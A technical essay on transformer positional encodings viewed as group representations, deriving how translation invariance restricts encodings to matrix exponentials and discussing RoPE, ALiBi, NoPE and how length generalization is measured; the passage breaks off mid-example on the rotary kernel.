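# Positional encodings as group representations, and what they do to length generalization

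## Attention, position and the group theory needed

A positional encoding is any rule that makes the computation of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, depend on the positions of its tokens. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model's designer has to supply information about order.

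Most of the positional encodings in use share some algebra. Moving along a sequence by three places and then by five is the same as moving by eight, and an encoding can be built to respect that. Group theory studies operations that combine in this way, and it narrows down which encodings are possible. Which of them are good is largely an empirical question. The answer depends on how well a model with a given encoding performs on inputs longer than its training inputs, which algorithms it learns, and how easily a researcher can work out what it does with position.

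### Attention and the causal mask

The standard form of attention comes from *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017). The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the token at position i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key at each position j and divides by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The result is the logit ℓ_ij. A function called softmax then turns the row of logits into positive weights that add up to one:

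a_ij = exp(ℓ_ij) / Σ_m exp(ℓ_im)

The output at position i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer has several heads, which each do this computation in parallel with their own matrices.

The positions i and j appear in this computation only as labels. For example, in the three-token sentence "dog bites man", the query of "bites" might have a logit of 2 with the key of "dog", 0 with its own key and 1 with the key of "man". The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the values are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, the output at "bites" is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42. Reordering the sentence to "man bites dog" changes only the order in which the terms are summed, so the output is still 0.42. The outputs at "dog" and "man" also stay the same, but trade places. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that reordering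 the inputs always reorders the outputs in the same way and does nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. Stacking more layers preserves this property, because the other operations in a transformer work on each token separately.

Models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so they use a causal mask, which sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity and their weights to zero. This mask makes the output depend on word order. With it, "bites" draws only on itself and the word before it, so its output is 0.88 in "dog bites man" and −0.73 in "man bites dog". *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked attention is not permutation equivariant.

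The mask is a weak source of order, though. The last token attends to every token before it, so swapping two earlier tokens doesn't change its output in the first layer. The swap can affect it only from the second layer on, through the changed outputs of the earlier tokens. Without a mask, the swap would have no effect on it at any depth, as *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) points out. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested whether the mask can replace a full encoding. When the training data favored tokens at both ends of the sequence, models with an explicit encoding learned to favor both ends, but a masked model without one (NoPE) learned to favor only the beginning.

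### Absolute and relative encodings

Under an absolute encoding, the logit can depend on the two positions themselves. The simplest version learns one vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token there. A table of these vectors learned from sequences of 512 tokens has no entry for position 513, so this method cannot handle longer inputs, as Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) observe in *Train Short, Test Long*. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) raises a second difficulty, which is that the table grows with the length of the input.

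Under a relative encoding, the logit depends on positions only through the offset, the distance between the query's position and the key's. If the content of the query and key is held fixed and the logits are written in a grid, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position, every entry on a given diagonal is the same. An essay on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, uses this picture and gives the usual argument for relative encodings, which is that if a model has access to the absolute index, it is unclear what should happen at an index larger than any in training. The argument is fair but incomplete, because long inputs also contain offsets larger than any in training, and a relative encoding does not remove those. A model trained on sequences of 1,000 tokens, for example, has never computed a logit at offset 1,500.

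A relative encoding makes the logit for a given query and key depend only on their offset, but the model can still learn something about absolute position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the most common relative encoding, turns queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions. Softmax then divides by a sum over all visible tokens, and under a causal mask the number of visible tokens depends on the query's position. If all logits were equal, a query with four visible tokens would give each a weight of 1/4, and a query with a hundred would give each 1/100. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much of the variation in a head's logits absolute position explains beyond what the offset explains, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, all of which use RoPE. In the most affected head of each model,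 the share ranged from 5% in Llama to 24% in Mistral, and nearly all of the effect was in the first 25 tokens. Removing the mask eliminated between 49% and 80% of it at the first five positions. They trace the rest to the activations: the first token attends only to itself, and later heads use the signal it carries. This split is approximate, since removing the mask also changes the activations.

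### Groups, representations and generators

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set and satisfies three laws. Grouping does not affect the result, so (a·b)·c = a·(b·c). An identity element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity.

The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −5 as the inverse of 5. Interpreted as shifts along a sequence, they are the group that matters most for text. The rotations of a plane also form a group. The operation is to perform one rotation after the other, the identity is the rotation by zero degrees, and the inverse of a rotation is the same turn in the opposite direction.

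A rotation through the angle θ is also a 2-by-2 matrix R(θ), with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Performing two rotations in a row should amount to multiplying their matrices, and it is worth checking this once with numbers:

```
R(30°)              R(60°)              R(30°)·R(60°)
0.866  −0.500       0.500  −0.866       0  −1
0.500   0.866       0.866   0.500       1   0
```

The top left entry of the product is 0.866 × 0.500 − 0.500 × 0.866 = 0, and the top right entry is −0.75 − 0.25 = −1. The product is exactly R(90°). Swapping the rows and columns of R(30°) gives its transpose, which is R(−30°), the inverse of R(30°). A matrix whose transpose is its inverse is called orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and dot products, and in the plane they are the rotations and the reflections.

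A homomorphism is a map φ from one group to another that respects their operations, so φ(a·b) = φ(a)·φ(b). A representation is a homomorphism into invertible matrices, with matrix multiplication as the operation. Sending the integer n to R(n × 30°) is a representation of the integers. The calculation above shows one instance, where the matrices for shifts by 1 and 2 multiply to the matrix for a shift by 3. In *Algebraic Positional Encodings*, Kogkalidis, Bernardy and Garg (2023) build their encoding for sequences this way, picking one orthogonal matrix W and using W^n for a shift by n places. Such a map can lose information by sending different shifts to the same matrix. At 30° per place, a shift by 12 gives the identity matrix, the same as no shift.

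Two elements commute if their order makes no difference. Shifts commute with each other, and so do rotations of the plane, but a rotation and a reflection usually don't. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 90° and then reflecting it across the horizontal axis gives (0, −1), while reflecting first and then rotating gives (0, 1). Order also matters in some data. In a branching tree, as Kogkalidis and colleagues note, taking the first branch and then the second leads to a different node from taking the second and then the first, so an encoding for trees needs matrices that don't commute.

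Positions need not be whole numbers. Measurements may arrive at irregular times, and then the encoding needs a matrix A(t) for every real shift t, with A(s + t) = A(s)A(t). If A also varies continuously with t, the family is a one-parameter group, and a standard theorem gives its form: A(t) = exp(tL) for some fixed matrix L, called the generator. The matrix exponential is the ordinary power series with a matrix put in:

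exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

For rotations, the generator is the matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Since J² = −I, the even terms in the power series for exp(θJ) add up to cos θ times the identity and the odd terms to sin θ times J, so exp(θJ) = R(θ). At 30°, or 0.5236 radians, the first three even terms give 1 − 0.1371 + 0.0031 = 0.866, which matches cos 30° to three decimal places. Other choices of L give matrices that stretch, shrink or shear.

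(Algebra has an older use of "generator", for an element whose repeated combination yields the whole group. Kogkalidis and colleagues use the word in that sense, and their generator is W. When W is a rotation the two senses describe the same thing, because W = exp(L) for some L. A reflection has no real L.)

### The symmetry of a task and the symmetry of an encoding

An encoding has shift symmetry if moving the query and the key by the same number of positions leaves the logit unchanged. Let the query and the key both be the vector (1, 0), and rotate each by 30° per position. At positions 5 and 3 they point 60° apart, and their dot product is 0.5. They are also 60° apart at positions 105 and 103, so the dot product is the same.

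A task has shift symmetry if moving the input moves the answer with it. Marking every word that repeats the word before it has this symmetry, because if you add ten words to the start of the text, the existing marks all move ten places. Finding the middle word of a text does not, because the answer depends on where the text starts and ends. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) shows that a layer with a relative encoding is equivariant to shifts, though for text a causal mask and the edges of the input qualify this result. Whether the task itself has shift symmetry depends on the data, and may not be apparent from short training inputs.

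In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) trained a small RoPE model on sequences of eight item–label pairs followed by a query item, whose correct label was always that of the fifth pair. Both "take the label seven places back" and "take the label of the pair just past the middle" fit this data perfectly. With sixteen pairs, the two rules select different labels, because the one just past the middle is now fifteen places back. The trained model kept to the fixed offset. Halving all of RoPE's angles, so that fifteen places turned a vector as far as seven and a half had before, moved the model's attention toward the middle. Which behavior counts as generalizing depends on the task the experimenter intended, and the training data doesn't determine that.

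### Length generalization and how to measure it

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, define it similarly, as the ability to process such sequences effectively. The term presupposes that the model performs well at the training length, and *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) treats it as undefined for a task the model never learned at that length. Researchers measure length generalization in at least three ways, which can give different results.

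One measure is perplexity on long text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the token that comes next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten options scores 10, and lower is better. Press and colleagues trained models on 512-token segments of Wikipedia text. With the original transformer's encoding, perplexity rose from 20.1 at 512 tokens to 43.5 at 1,012. With their own method, ALiBi, which subtracts from each logit a penalty proportional to the offset, perplexity fell from 19.7 at 512 tokens to 18.3 at more than 15,000.

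Press and colleagues found that most of the gain comes from how perplexity is averaged. The first tokens of any segment are hard to predict because they have little text before them. Longer segments mean fewer such tokens, so the average improves even if the model ignores distant text. Kamber and Parhi avoid this problem by plotting perplexity separately for each position. But most tokens are predictable from nearby text, so a model can still reach low perplexity without using the long context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, reached perplexities comparable to those of models built for much longer text. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), computing perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends on the long context restores its correlation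 with performance on long-context tasks.

A stricter measure is exact accuracy on a synthetic task, where the experimenter knows the right answer at every length. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100%, and counted a task as solved at a given size if one trained model stayed above 90% at every test size up to it. Different tasks needed different encodings. The rule is lenient in requiring only one success among 135 trained models (three model sizes, nine encodings and five random seeds). Meeting it shows that training can find a solution that carries over to larger inputs, but not how often it does.

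Perplexity can improve greatly while accuracy stays low. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 2 long strings of arithmetic problems and rescaled RoPE's angles to extend its context window. Between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the rescaling lowered perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but few answers were exactly correct. With the window extended to 16,384 tokens, perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, which is worse than guessing digits at random.

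The third measure is whether the model can retrieve a particular piece of information from far back in the context. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, isolate this by keeping the window at 256 tokens and changing only how far back the relevant tokens lie. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 positions, then tested them on other delays. All the encodings did well inside the trained range. Outside it, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, which Nevermann and Gros read as confirmation that a masked model can learn relative positions without a positional encoding. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that a mask alone produces only a bias toward the beginning, though the tasks were quite different. Unfamiliar positions can't explain RoPE's failure, because every position in the window, and every offset between positions, occurred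 in training. The new delays required the model to use offsets that it hadn't needed for the training task.

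## What translation invariance forces on a positional encoding

Puranik (2026), in the Jane Street essay, asked which encodings are possible, whereas experiments can compare only those already proposed. Six premises rule out all but a few families, and the proof uses little more than matrix multiplication.

### From six premises to one matrix

Place a query q at position i and a key k at position j, where positions can be any real numbers. The premises are these:

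1. Separate action: the encoding transforms the query using only i and the key using only j, and the logit is the dot product of the results (the division by √d makes no difference here).
2. Linearity: both transformations are matrices, F(i) for the query and G(j) for the key, so the logit is qᵀF(i)ᵀG(j)k.
3. Fixed finite dimension: F(i) and G(j) are square matrices whose size d does not grow with the input.
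4. Translation invariance: F(i+c)ᵀG(j+c) = F(i)ᵀG(j) for every shift c.
5. Normalization: F(i)ᵀG(i) = I, so the encoding drops out at offset zero.
6. Continuity: a small change in the offset changes F(i)ᵀG(j) only slightly.

The encoding transforms queries and keys separately because this takes only 2n transformations for a sequence of n tokens, whereas adjusting every pair individually would take n². Requiring the product at offset zero to be the identity sacrifices little generality. If the product is some other invertible matrix M, the learned key matrix can absorb it.

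Translation invariance means that F(i)ᵀG(j) depends only on the offset t = i − j. Call it A(t), so that the logit is qᵀA(t)k. The group law follows in three lines:

```
A(s)·A(t) = F(s+t)ᵀG(t) · F(t)ᵀG(0)     positions s+t and t, then t and 0
          = F(s+t)ᵀG(0)                 because G(t)F(t)ᵀ = I
          = A(s+t)
```

The second line uses the normalization F(t)ᵀG(t) = I with the factors swapped. The swap is always valid for square matrices but can fail in infinitely many dimensions, so this is one place where the argument needs the third premise.

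Because A is continuous and obeys the group law, it is also differentiable. The group law gives A(t+h) − A(t) = A(t)(A(h) − I). Dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives A′(t) = A(t)L, where L = A′(0). The only solution with A(0) = I is A(t) = exp(tL), so the fixed matrix L, called the generator, determines the whole encoding.

A model can apply such an encoding by multiplying the key at position j by exp(−jL) and the query at position i by the transpose of exp(iL). Their dot product is then qᵀexp((i−j)L)k. When L generates rotations, a query and a key at the same position are multiplied by the same matrix. In general the two matrices differ, and the query's matrix must be the inverse transpose of the key's. *Jordan-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) states this rule explicitly. For a decay at rate γ, for example, the key is scaled up by e^(γj) and the query down by e^(−γi).

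*Linearized Relative Positional Encoding* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) requires the same matrix M(i) for both queries and keys. At offset zero that gives M(i)ᵀM(i) = I, so M(i) must be orthogonal (or unitary, the equivalent for complex numbers). This rules out the decays and polynomials that separate matrices allow. *Learning the RoPEs* (2025) contains the same argument for positions in two and three dimensions.

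### Reading the families off the generator

Generators that differ only by a change of basis give the same encoding in practice, because the learned query and key matrices can absorb the difference. So only the Jordan form of L matters. Every square matrix can be put in this form by a change of basis, possibly a complex one. The form consists of independent blocks along the diagonal, each with a single eigenvalue λ on its diagonal and ones just above the diagonal.

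Write a block of size m as λI + N, where N holds the ones. Since N^m = 0, the exponential series stops early:

exp(t(λI + N)) = e^(λt) · (I + tN + t²N²/2 + … + t^(m−1)N^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

A block of size 1 gives the number e^(λt). A block of size 2 gives a matrix with rows (e^(λt), t·e^(λt)) and (0, e^(λt)). When L is real, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs. A pair with real part −γ and imaginary parts ±ω acts on two real coordinates as the damped rotation e^(−γt)R(ωt).

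| Eigenvalue of L | Block size | Factors in the logit at offset t | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (constant) | NoPE |
| −γ | 1 | e^(−γt) | decay in many linear-attention models |
| imaginary pair ±ω | 1 | cos ωt, sin ωt | RoPE |
| −γ with imaginary parts ±ω | 1 | e^(−γt) cos ωt, e^(−γt) sin ωt | RetNet, Mamba-3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1, t | ALiBi, with extra constant coordinates |
| −γ with imaginary parts ±ω | m | t^r e^(−γt) cos ωt and t^r e^(−γt) sin ωt, for r below m | Jordan-RoPE |

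Linear attention drops the softmax so that compute grows linearly with length instead of quadratically, and RetNet and Mamba-3 are sequence models in that tradition. A single encoding can combine several kinds of blocks. In a head with 128 coordinates, RoPE consists of 64 rotations at different speeds.

The symmetry also permits eigenvalues with a positive real part. Puranik rejects them on practical grounds, since a key's influence would grow exponentially with its distance. Decay has a similar problem in a model without a causal mask, because the keys of later tokens have negative offsets, where e^(−γt) grows.

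The classification unexpectedly included blocks larger than 1. Puranik found no earlier work on them and at first expected them to have no practical use. A reader then objected that the classification left out ALiBi, but ALiBi turned out to need one of these larger blocks. The combination of polynomial and rotation remained open until Zhang built an encoding from it.

### Which functions of the offset are available

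With the contents of the query and key fixed, the positional kernel is the logit as a function of the offset t. It is an exponential polynomial, meaning a sum of at most d terms of the form t^r e^(λt), each with its own coefficient.

At whole-number positions, each value of these kernels is a fixed combination of the d values before it. For a single rotation by ω per position, this recurrence is b(t+1) = 2cos(ω)·b(t) − b(t−1). If ω is 30° and the kernel is 1 at offset 0 and 0.866 at offset 1, its value at offset 2 is 2 × 0.866 × 0.866 − 1 = 0.5, which equals cos 60°. Once the generator is known, d consecutive values therefore determine the kernel at every other offset, including those beyond the training length, though the values there may not be useful.

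Lian (2026) proved in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* that no kernel of this form can behave like −c·log t at large offsets. An unbounded exponential polynomial repeatedly reaches values at least proportional to t, so it cannot grow as slowly as a logarithm. The kernel cannot behave like 1/t either, because these sums either vanish exponentially fast or don't vanish at all. KERPLE, a family of relative encodings, does include a logarithmic penalty, but the model adds it directly to the logit.

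The exclusion matters little over a limited range of offsets, because a sum of enough exponentials can approximate a logarithm as closely as one likes there. The two differ beyond that range, but even then the missing functions may not be much of a loss. Lian trained models with 25 million parameters on 512-token inputs and expected logarithmic penalties to carry over best to longer text, but penalties that grow linearly did at least as well. These were small models trained on one corpus, so the comparison is only suggestive.

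### How firm the premises are

Continuity matters only when positions are real numbers. In that case, the discontinuous solutions can't be described without the axiom of choice, as Puranik notes, and no computer could evaluate one. Text positions are whole numbers, so A(n) = W^n works for any invertible matrix W and doesn't require a generator.

The simplest new case is one-dimensional, with W = −1, which maps position n to (−1)^n. Its kernel adds to the logit at even offsets and subtracts at odd ones. Because e^L is positive for every real number L, W has no real generator, and the continuous classification does not include this encoding. In two dimensions, −I does have a real generator because it is the rotation by 180°. In general, a real invertible matrix has a real generator exactly when each Jordan block with a negative eigenvalue occurs an even number of times.

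Researchers have treated these extra cases differently. Kogkalidis and colleagues allow reflections, and therefore (−1)^n, but argue that for sequences the transformer's trainable weights make the difference unimportant. This is plausible, since a half-turn produces the same kernel if its second coordinate stays at zero, although that coordinate is then wasted. *Learning the RoPEs* excludes reflections to suit gradient-based training. Rotations have determinant 1 and reflections −1, so no continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects them. Qin and colleagues include encodings that apply the same permutation of the coordinates one more time at each position. Swapping two coordinates, for example, has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the resulting encoding contains a copy of (−1)^n.

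Linearity is a choice, and Puranik concedes that it "isn't rigorously justifiable". A linear encoding takes little compute and keeps the algebra tractable, but linearity excludes some encodings that people use, such as ALiBi. If q is the zero vector, ALiBi's penalty remains, whereas qᵀA(t)k would be zero. Appending constant coordinates to the query and key lets the linear form express ALiBi and any other additive penalty that is an exponential polynomial.

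In T5, a language model from Google, each attention head learns one bias per bucket of offsets and adds it to the logit. Short offsets have their own buckets, longer ones share buckets of increasing width, and all offsets past 128 share the last bucket. The bias depends only on the offset, so it is translation-invariant. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) puts T5's biases in the same shift-invariant class as RoPE and ALiBi.

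No encoding of fixed finite dimension can reproduce the bucketed biases unless every bucket holds the same number. Past offset 128 the kernel is a constant c. If such an encoding did reproduce it, subtracting c would leave an exponential polynomial that is zero at every offset from there on. Since A is invertible, the polynomial's recurrence also runs backward, so the kernel would have to equal c at the short offsets as well.

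The word "fixed" matters here. For inputs of up to 512 tokens, 512 extra coordinates that move one step around a cycle at each position can reproduce any table of 512 biases. But a head might have only 128 coordinates in total, and the table would repeat from offset 512, so a token 512 positions away would get the same bias as the current one.

T5 avoids the restriction because it adds its bias to the dot products of every query with every key, which ordinary attention already computes. Linear attention is faster because it never computes these dot products individually, so biases of this kind are generally unusable there, as Qin and colleagues point out. Translation invariance alone therefore permits any function of the offset. The list of families becomes narrow when we also require separate action, linearity and a fixed dimension, mostly to save computation.

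### Why invariant logits do not make an invariant model

A model can have translation-invariant logits and still process a passage differently depending on where it occurs. In NoPE, for example, A(t) is the identity at every offset, so shifting or otherwise rearranging the tokens doesn't change the logit of a given query and key. A NoPE model can still be sensitive to word order, which would be impossible if invariant logits guaranteed invariant processing.

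A transformer without a causal mask needs a positional encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models to fill in missing words using context on both sides. These models reached perplexities of about 4 with positional encodings and 147 without. Removing the encoding had little effect on models that predict the next token under a causal mask. At 1.3 billion parameters, their perplexity was 13.10 with no positional encoding (NoPE), 13.05 with learned absolute positions and 12.51 with ALiBi.

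Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that the first layer of a NoPE model can use the causal mask to recover absolute position. Suppose every input begins with the same special token, and one coordinate of the value vector is 1 for this token and 0 for all others. A head whose logits are all equal gives the same weight to each of the n tokens visible from position n, so its output in that coordinate is 1/n. Later computation can turn this into n.

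Besides the mask, the construction needs a recognizable first token to mark where the count begins. Inserting ten words right after that token changes the head's output at a later word from 1/4 to 1/14, although no logit changes. Kazemnejad and colleagues also proved that later layers can compare two such counts to produce logits with a term that depends on the offset, so a model with no positional encoding can implement a relative one.

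Counting this way gets harder at later positions. Positions 4 and 5 give 0.25 and 0.2, but positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth. Telling neighbors apart therefore takes rapidly growing weights, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) observes, and absolute encodings remain the more powerful source of position. Averaging also provides a second signal that needs no special token, because an average over more tokens fluctuates less. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reviews the result that the variance of the hidden vectors falls with position in a newly initialized NoPE model.

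These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Haviv and colleagues checked by training a small network to predict each token's position from its hidden vector. In the first layer of the NoPE model, the network did no better than chance. By the middle layers, it did about as well as on a model with learned absolute positions, though its predictions became less precise late in the sequence, as one would expect from a signal like 1/n. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the NoPE model's loss from about 4 to about 11, so the model does rely on order, but it need not rely on the absolute count. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns and found that NoPE's were most like those of T5's relative biases and least like those of absolute encodings and RoPE. The model may use absolute position mainly to compute offsets, but similarity between attention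 patterns is indirect evidence for that.

The same route is open to a model with any encoding in the table, as long as it has a causal mask.

### A short history of the group view

Kogkalidis and colleagues credit two earlier papers, one by Wang and colleagues in 2020 and one by the inventors of RoPE, with treating positions as length-preserving multiplications. This amounts to a homomorphism, though neither paper described it that way. Lim, Lawrence and colleagues made the connection explicit in a 2023 machine-learning workshop paper, *Positional Encodings as Group Representations*. They recast existing encodings for sequences, grids, graphs and curved surfaces as group representations, and derived new ones by choosing other groups. Their experiments were on neural representations of images and vector fields rather than language.

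Kogkalidis and colleagues, working in parallel, derived their orthogonal matrices from the structure of the positions. Their encodings clearly performed best in 8 of 13 tests, which covered translation, synthetic sequence and tree tasks, and image recognition.

Both of these projects focused on sequences and other structures as a whole, and the second used orthogonal matrices, which exclude ALiBi. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (GRAPE; Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes it by using one-parameter groups of unipotent matrices, which yield ALiBi, alongside groups of rotations, which include RoPE. Puranik, unaware of that paper, independently reached much the same mathematics, but aimed to list every encoding that the premises allow, whereas GRAPE develops and tests particular classes.

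In those tests, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on 50 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over seven standard benchmarks. Rotations more general than RoPE's scored 51.8% against RoPE's 51.7% at 353 million parameters, and 54.8% against 55.8% at 770 million. ALiBi scored higher than all of them at both sizes, with 52.9% and 56.4%. In these models, switching to a different family of encodings improved accuracy more than generalizing the rotations did.

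## Sinusoidal and rotary encodings as rotations

The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding and RoPE use the same family of rotation matrices. The sinusoidal encoding rotates one fixed vector and adds the result to each token's vector, whereas RoPE rotates the query and the key. RoPE's attention logits therefore depend on positions only through the offset between them, while the sinusoidal encoding's logits usually depend on the absolute positions too.

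### The sinusoidal vector as an orbit

Vaswani and colleagues gave each position n a vector p(n) with as many coordinates as a token's vector, and added the two before the first layer. The coordinates of p(n) come in pairs (cos ωn, sin ωn), and each pair has its own frequency ω. The angle-addition formulas show what a move by k positions does to a pair:

```
cos ω(n+k) = cos ωk · cos ωn − sin ωk · sin ωn
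sin ω(n+k) = sin ωk · cos ωn + cos ωk · sin ωn
```

The right-hand side is the rotation R(ωk) applied to the pair at position n. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also gives this derivation. For example, if ω is 30° per position, the pair at position 2 is (0.5, 0.866). Rotating it by another 30° gives (0, 1), the pair at position 3.

Let M(k) be the matrix with these 2-by-2 rotations along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then p(n+k) = M(k)p(n) for all n and k. Since M(k)M(l) = M(k+l), M is a representation of the group of shifts. Every sinusoidal vector is p(n) = M(n)p(0), so these vectors lie on the orbit of p(0), which is the set of points that the group's matrices reach from it. The starting vector p(0) is (1, 0) in every pair, and all the vectors on its orbit have the same length.

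Vaswani and colleagues chose this encoding because p(n+k) is a linear function of p(n), which they hypothesized would make it easy for a model to attend by relative position. A learned table of position vectors did almost as well in their translation tests, but they thought the sinusoidal encoding might also work on longer sequences. It did poorly on longer inputs in experiments by Press and colleagues. The linear relation between position vectors also doesn't make the attention logit depend only on relative position.

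### Four terms in the logit

Let x_i and x_j be the vectors of the two tokens before the encoding is added, and let B = W_QᵀW_K be the product of the learned query and key matrices. Leaving out the division by √d, the logit in the first layer is

```
(x_i + p_i)ᵀB(x_j + p_j) = x_iᵀBx_j + x_iᵀBp_j + p_iᵀBx_j + p_iᵀBp_j
```

*Momentum Attention* (2026) labels these terms content–content, content–position, position–content and position–position. The first doesn't involve position. The second depends on the key's absolute position, so a particular query word can favor keys near position 40 wherever the query is. The third depends on the query's absolute position in the same way. Neither the second nor the third can be a function of the offset i − j unless it is zero. A function of i or j alone that depends only on i − j must be constant, and a sum of these sines and cosines is constant only if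 it is zero.

The position–position term can depend on the offset alone. If B is the identity, the term equals the sum of cos((i−j)ω) over all the frequencies. For a general B, shifting both positions by c turns the term into p_iᵀM(c)ᵀBM(c)p_j. The sinusoidal vectors span the whole space, so the term stays the same for all i and j only if M(c)ᵀBM(c) = B, which means that B commutes with every M(c). Since the frequencies all differ, B must then consist of 2-by-2 blocks along the diagonal, each a scaled rotation. In the original transformer, B has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, and this condition leaves at most 512 free numbers. Training could approach such a matrix, but the architecture does not enforce it.

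The four-term split is exact only in the first layer. In later layers, the vectors entering attention already mix content with position, because the added position vector also passes through the values.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced RoPE, reviews earlier attempts to repair the expansion term by term. One replaced the key's sinusoidal vector with the vector for the offset, and the query's with learned constants. T5 replaced the last three terms with a learned bias. Researchers disagreed about the two middle terms. One group found little correlation between words and absolute positions, while another argued that fully modeling relative position requires these terms, with offsets in place of absolute positions.

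### The relative law of RoPE

Su and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, requiring the dot product to depend on positions only through the offset and then solving for the transformation. Consider a head with two coordinates, where each query and key has a length and an angle in the plane, and suppose the encoding changes nothing at position 0. The angle from the query to the key may depend on their positions only through the offset.

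When the query and key are both at position i, the offset is zero, so the angle between them must be the same as at position 0. The encoding must therefore rotate both by the same amount. This holds for every combination of query and key, so the amount can't depend on the vectors, and we can call it φ(i). If the key is one position after the query, the encoding adds φ(i+1) − φ(i) to the angle between them. The offset is the same for every i, so this difference must be a constant, ω. Since φ(0) = 0, it follows that φ(i) = iω.

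The lengths are less constrained. Their product must also depend only on the offset, but the lengths themselves can change with position, as they do in decaying encodings. Su and colleagues choose what they call a straightforward solution, in which the lengths stay constant. Pure rotation therefore follows from the relative law and the choice to preserve length.

The resulting law takes three lines to check:

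```
(R(iω)q)ᵀ(R(jω)k) = qᵀR(iω)ᵀR(jω)k
                  = qᵀR(−iω)R(jω)k       a rotation's transpose is its inverse
                  = qᵀR((j−i)ω)k         angles add
```

In terms of the offset t = i − j, the matrix is R(−ωt), and its generator is −ωJ. RoPE splits a head's d coordinates into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, which gives the same block matrix M as before. Because RoPE multiplies instead of adding, it produces no separate terms for absolute position. It acts on the queries and keys in every layer, but not on the values. In practice, a program multiplies each coordinate by a stored cosine and its partner by a stored sine, then combines the two, so it never builds the matrix.

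Su and colleagues pair neighboring coordinates. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other implementations, which pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. The conventions differ only in coordinate order, which the learned matrices can account for, but weights trained under one convention must be reordered to work under the other.

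### The frequency schedule

The relative law holds for any choice of frequencies. Su and colleagues took over the schedule from the sinusoidal encoding:

ω_m = 10000^(−2m/d), for m = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The number 10,000 is called the base. In a head with 128 coordinates, each pair turns about 13% more slowly than the one before it, and the speeds cover almost four orders of magnitude.

| Pair m | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn |
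|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,283 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,400 |

Fast pairs separate neighboring tokens well but soon return to the same angles. Slow pairs change steadily over thousands of tokens but, as *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) points out, barely distinguish adjacent positions. The slowest pair in the table turns by less than a hundredth of a degree per token.

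An experiment on images gives some idea of how much the range of frequencies matters. In *A Circular Argument*, van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. Applying RoPE separately to the horizontal and vertical coordinates gave 72.1% accuracy with the usual range of frequencies and 70.5% with a single frequency. Learned position vectors, added in the older way, gave 64.2%, so RoPE kept most of its advantage in this experiment with only one frequency. However, the images had only 16 × 16 patches, few enough for a single frequency to cover without repeating, and a text of several thousand tokens is more demanding.

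### The rotary kernel and its near-repetitions

For a given query and key, let a_m be the product of the lengths of their m-th pairs, and φ_m the angle of the query's pair minus the angle of the key's. At offset t, the rotations have changed this angle to ω_m t + φ_m, so the positional kernel is

b(t) = Σ_m a_m cos(ω_m t + φ_m)

The schedule fixes the frequencies, and the query and key determine the amplitudes a_m and phases φ_m, so every token pair can have a differently shaped kernel. The kernel never exceeds the sum of the amplitudes at any offset, which is one reason the rotations stay numerically stable on long inputs.

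Take just two frequencies, 1 and 0.1, with both amplitudes equal to ½ and both phases zero:

b(t) = ½ cos t + ½ cos 0.1t

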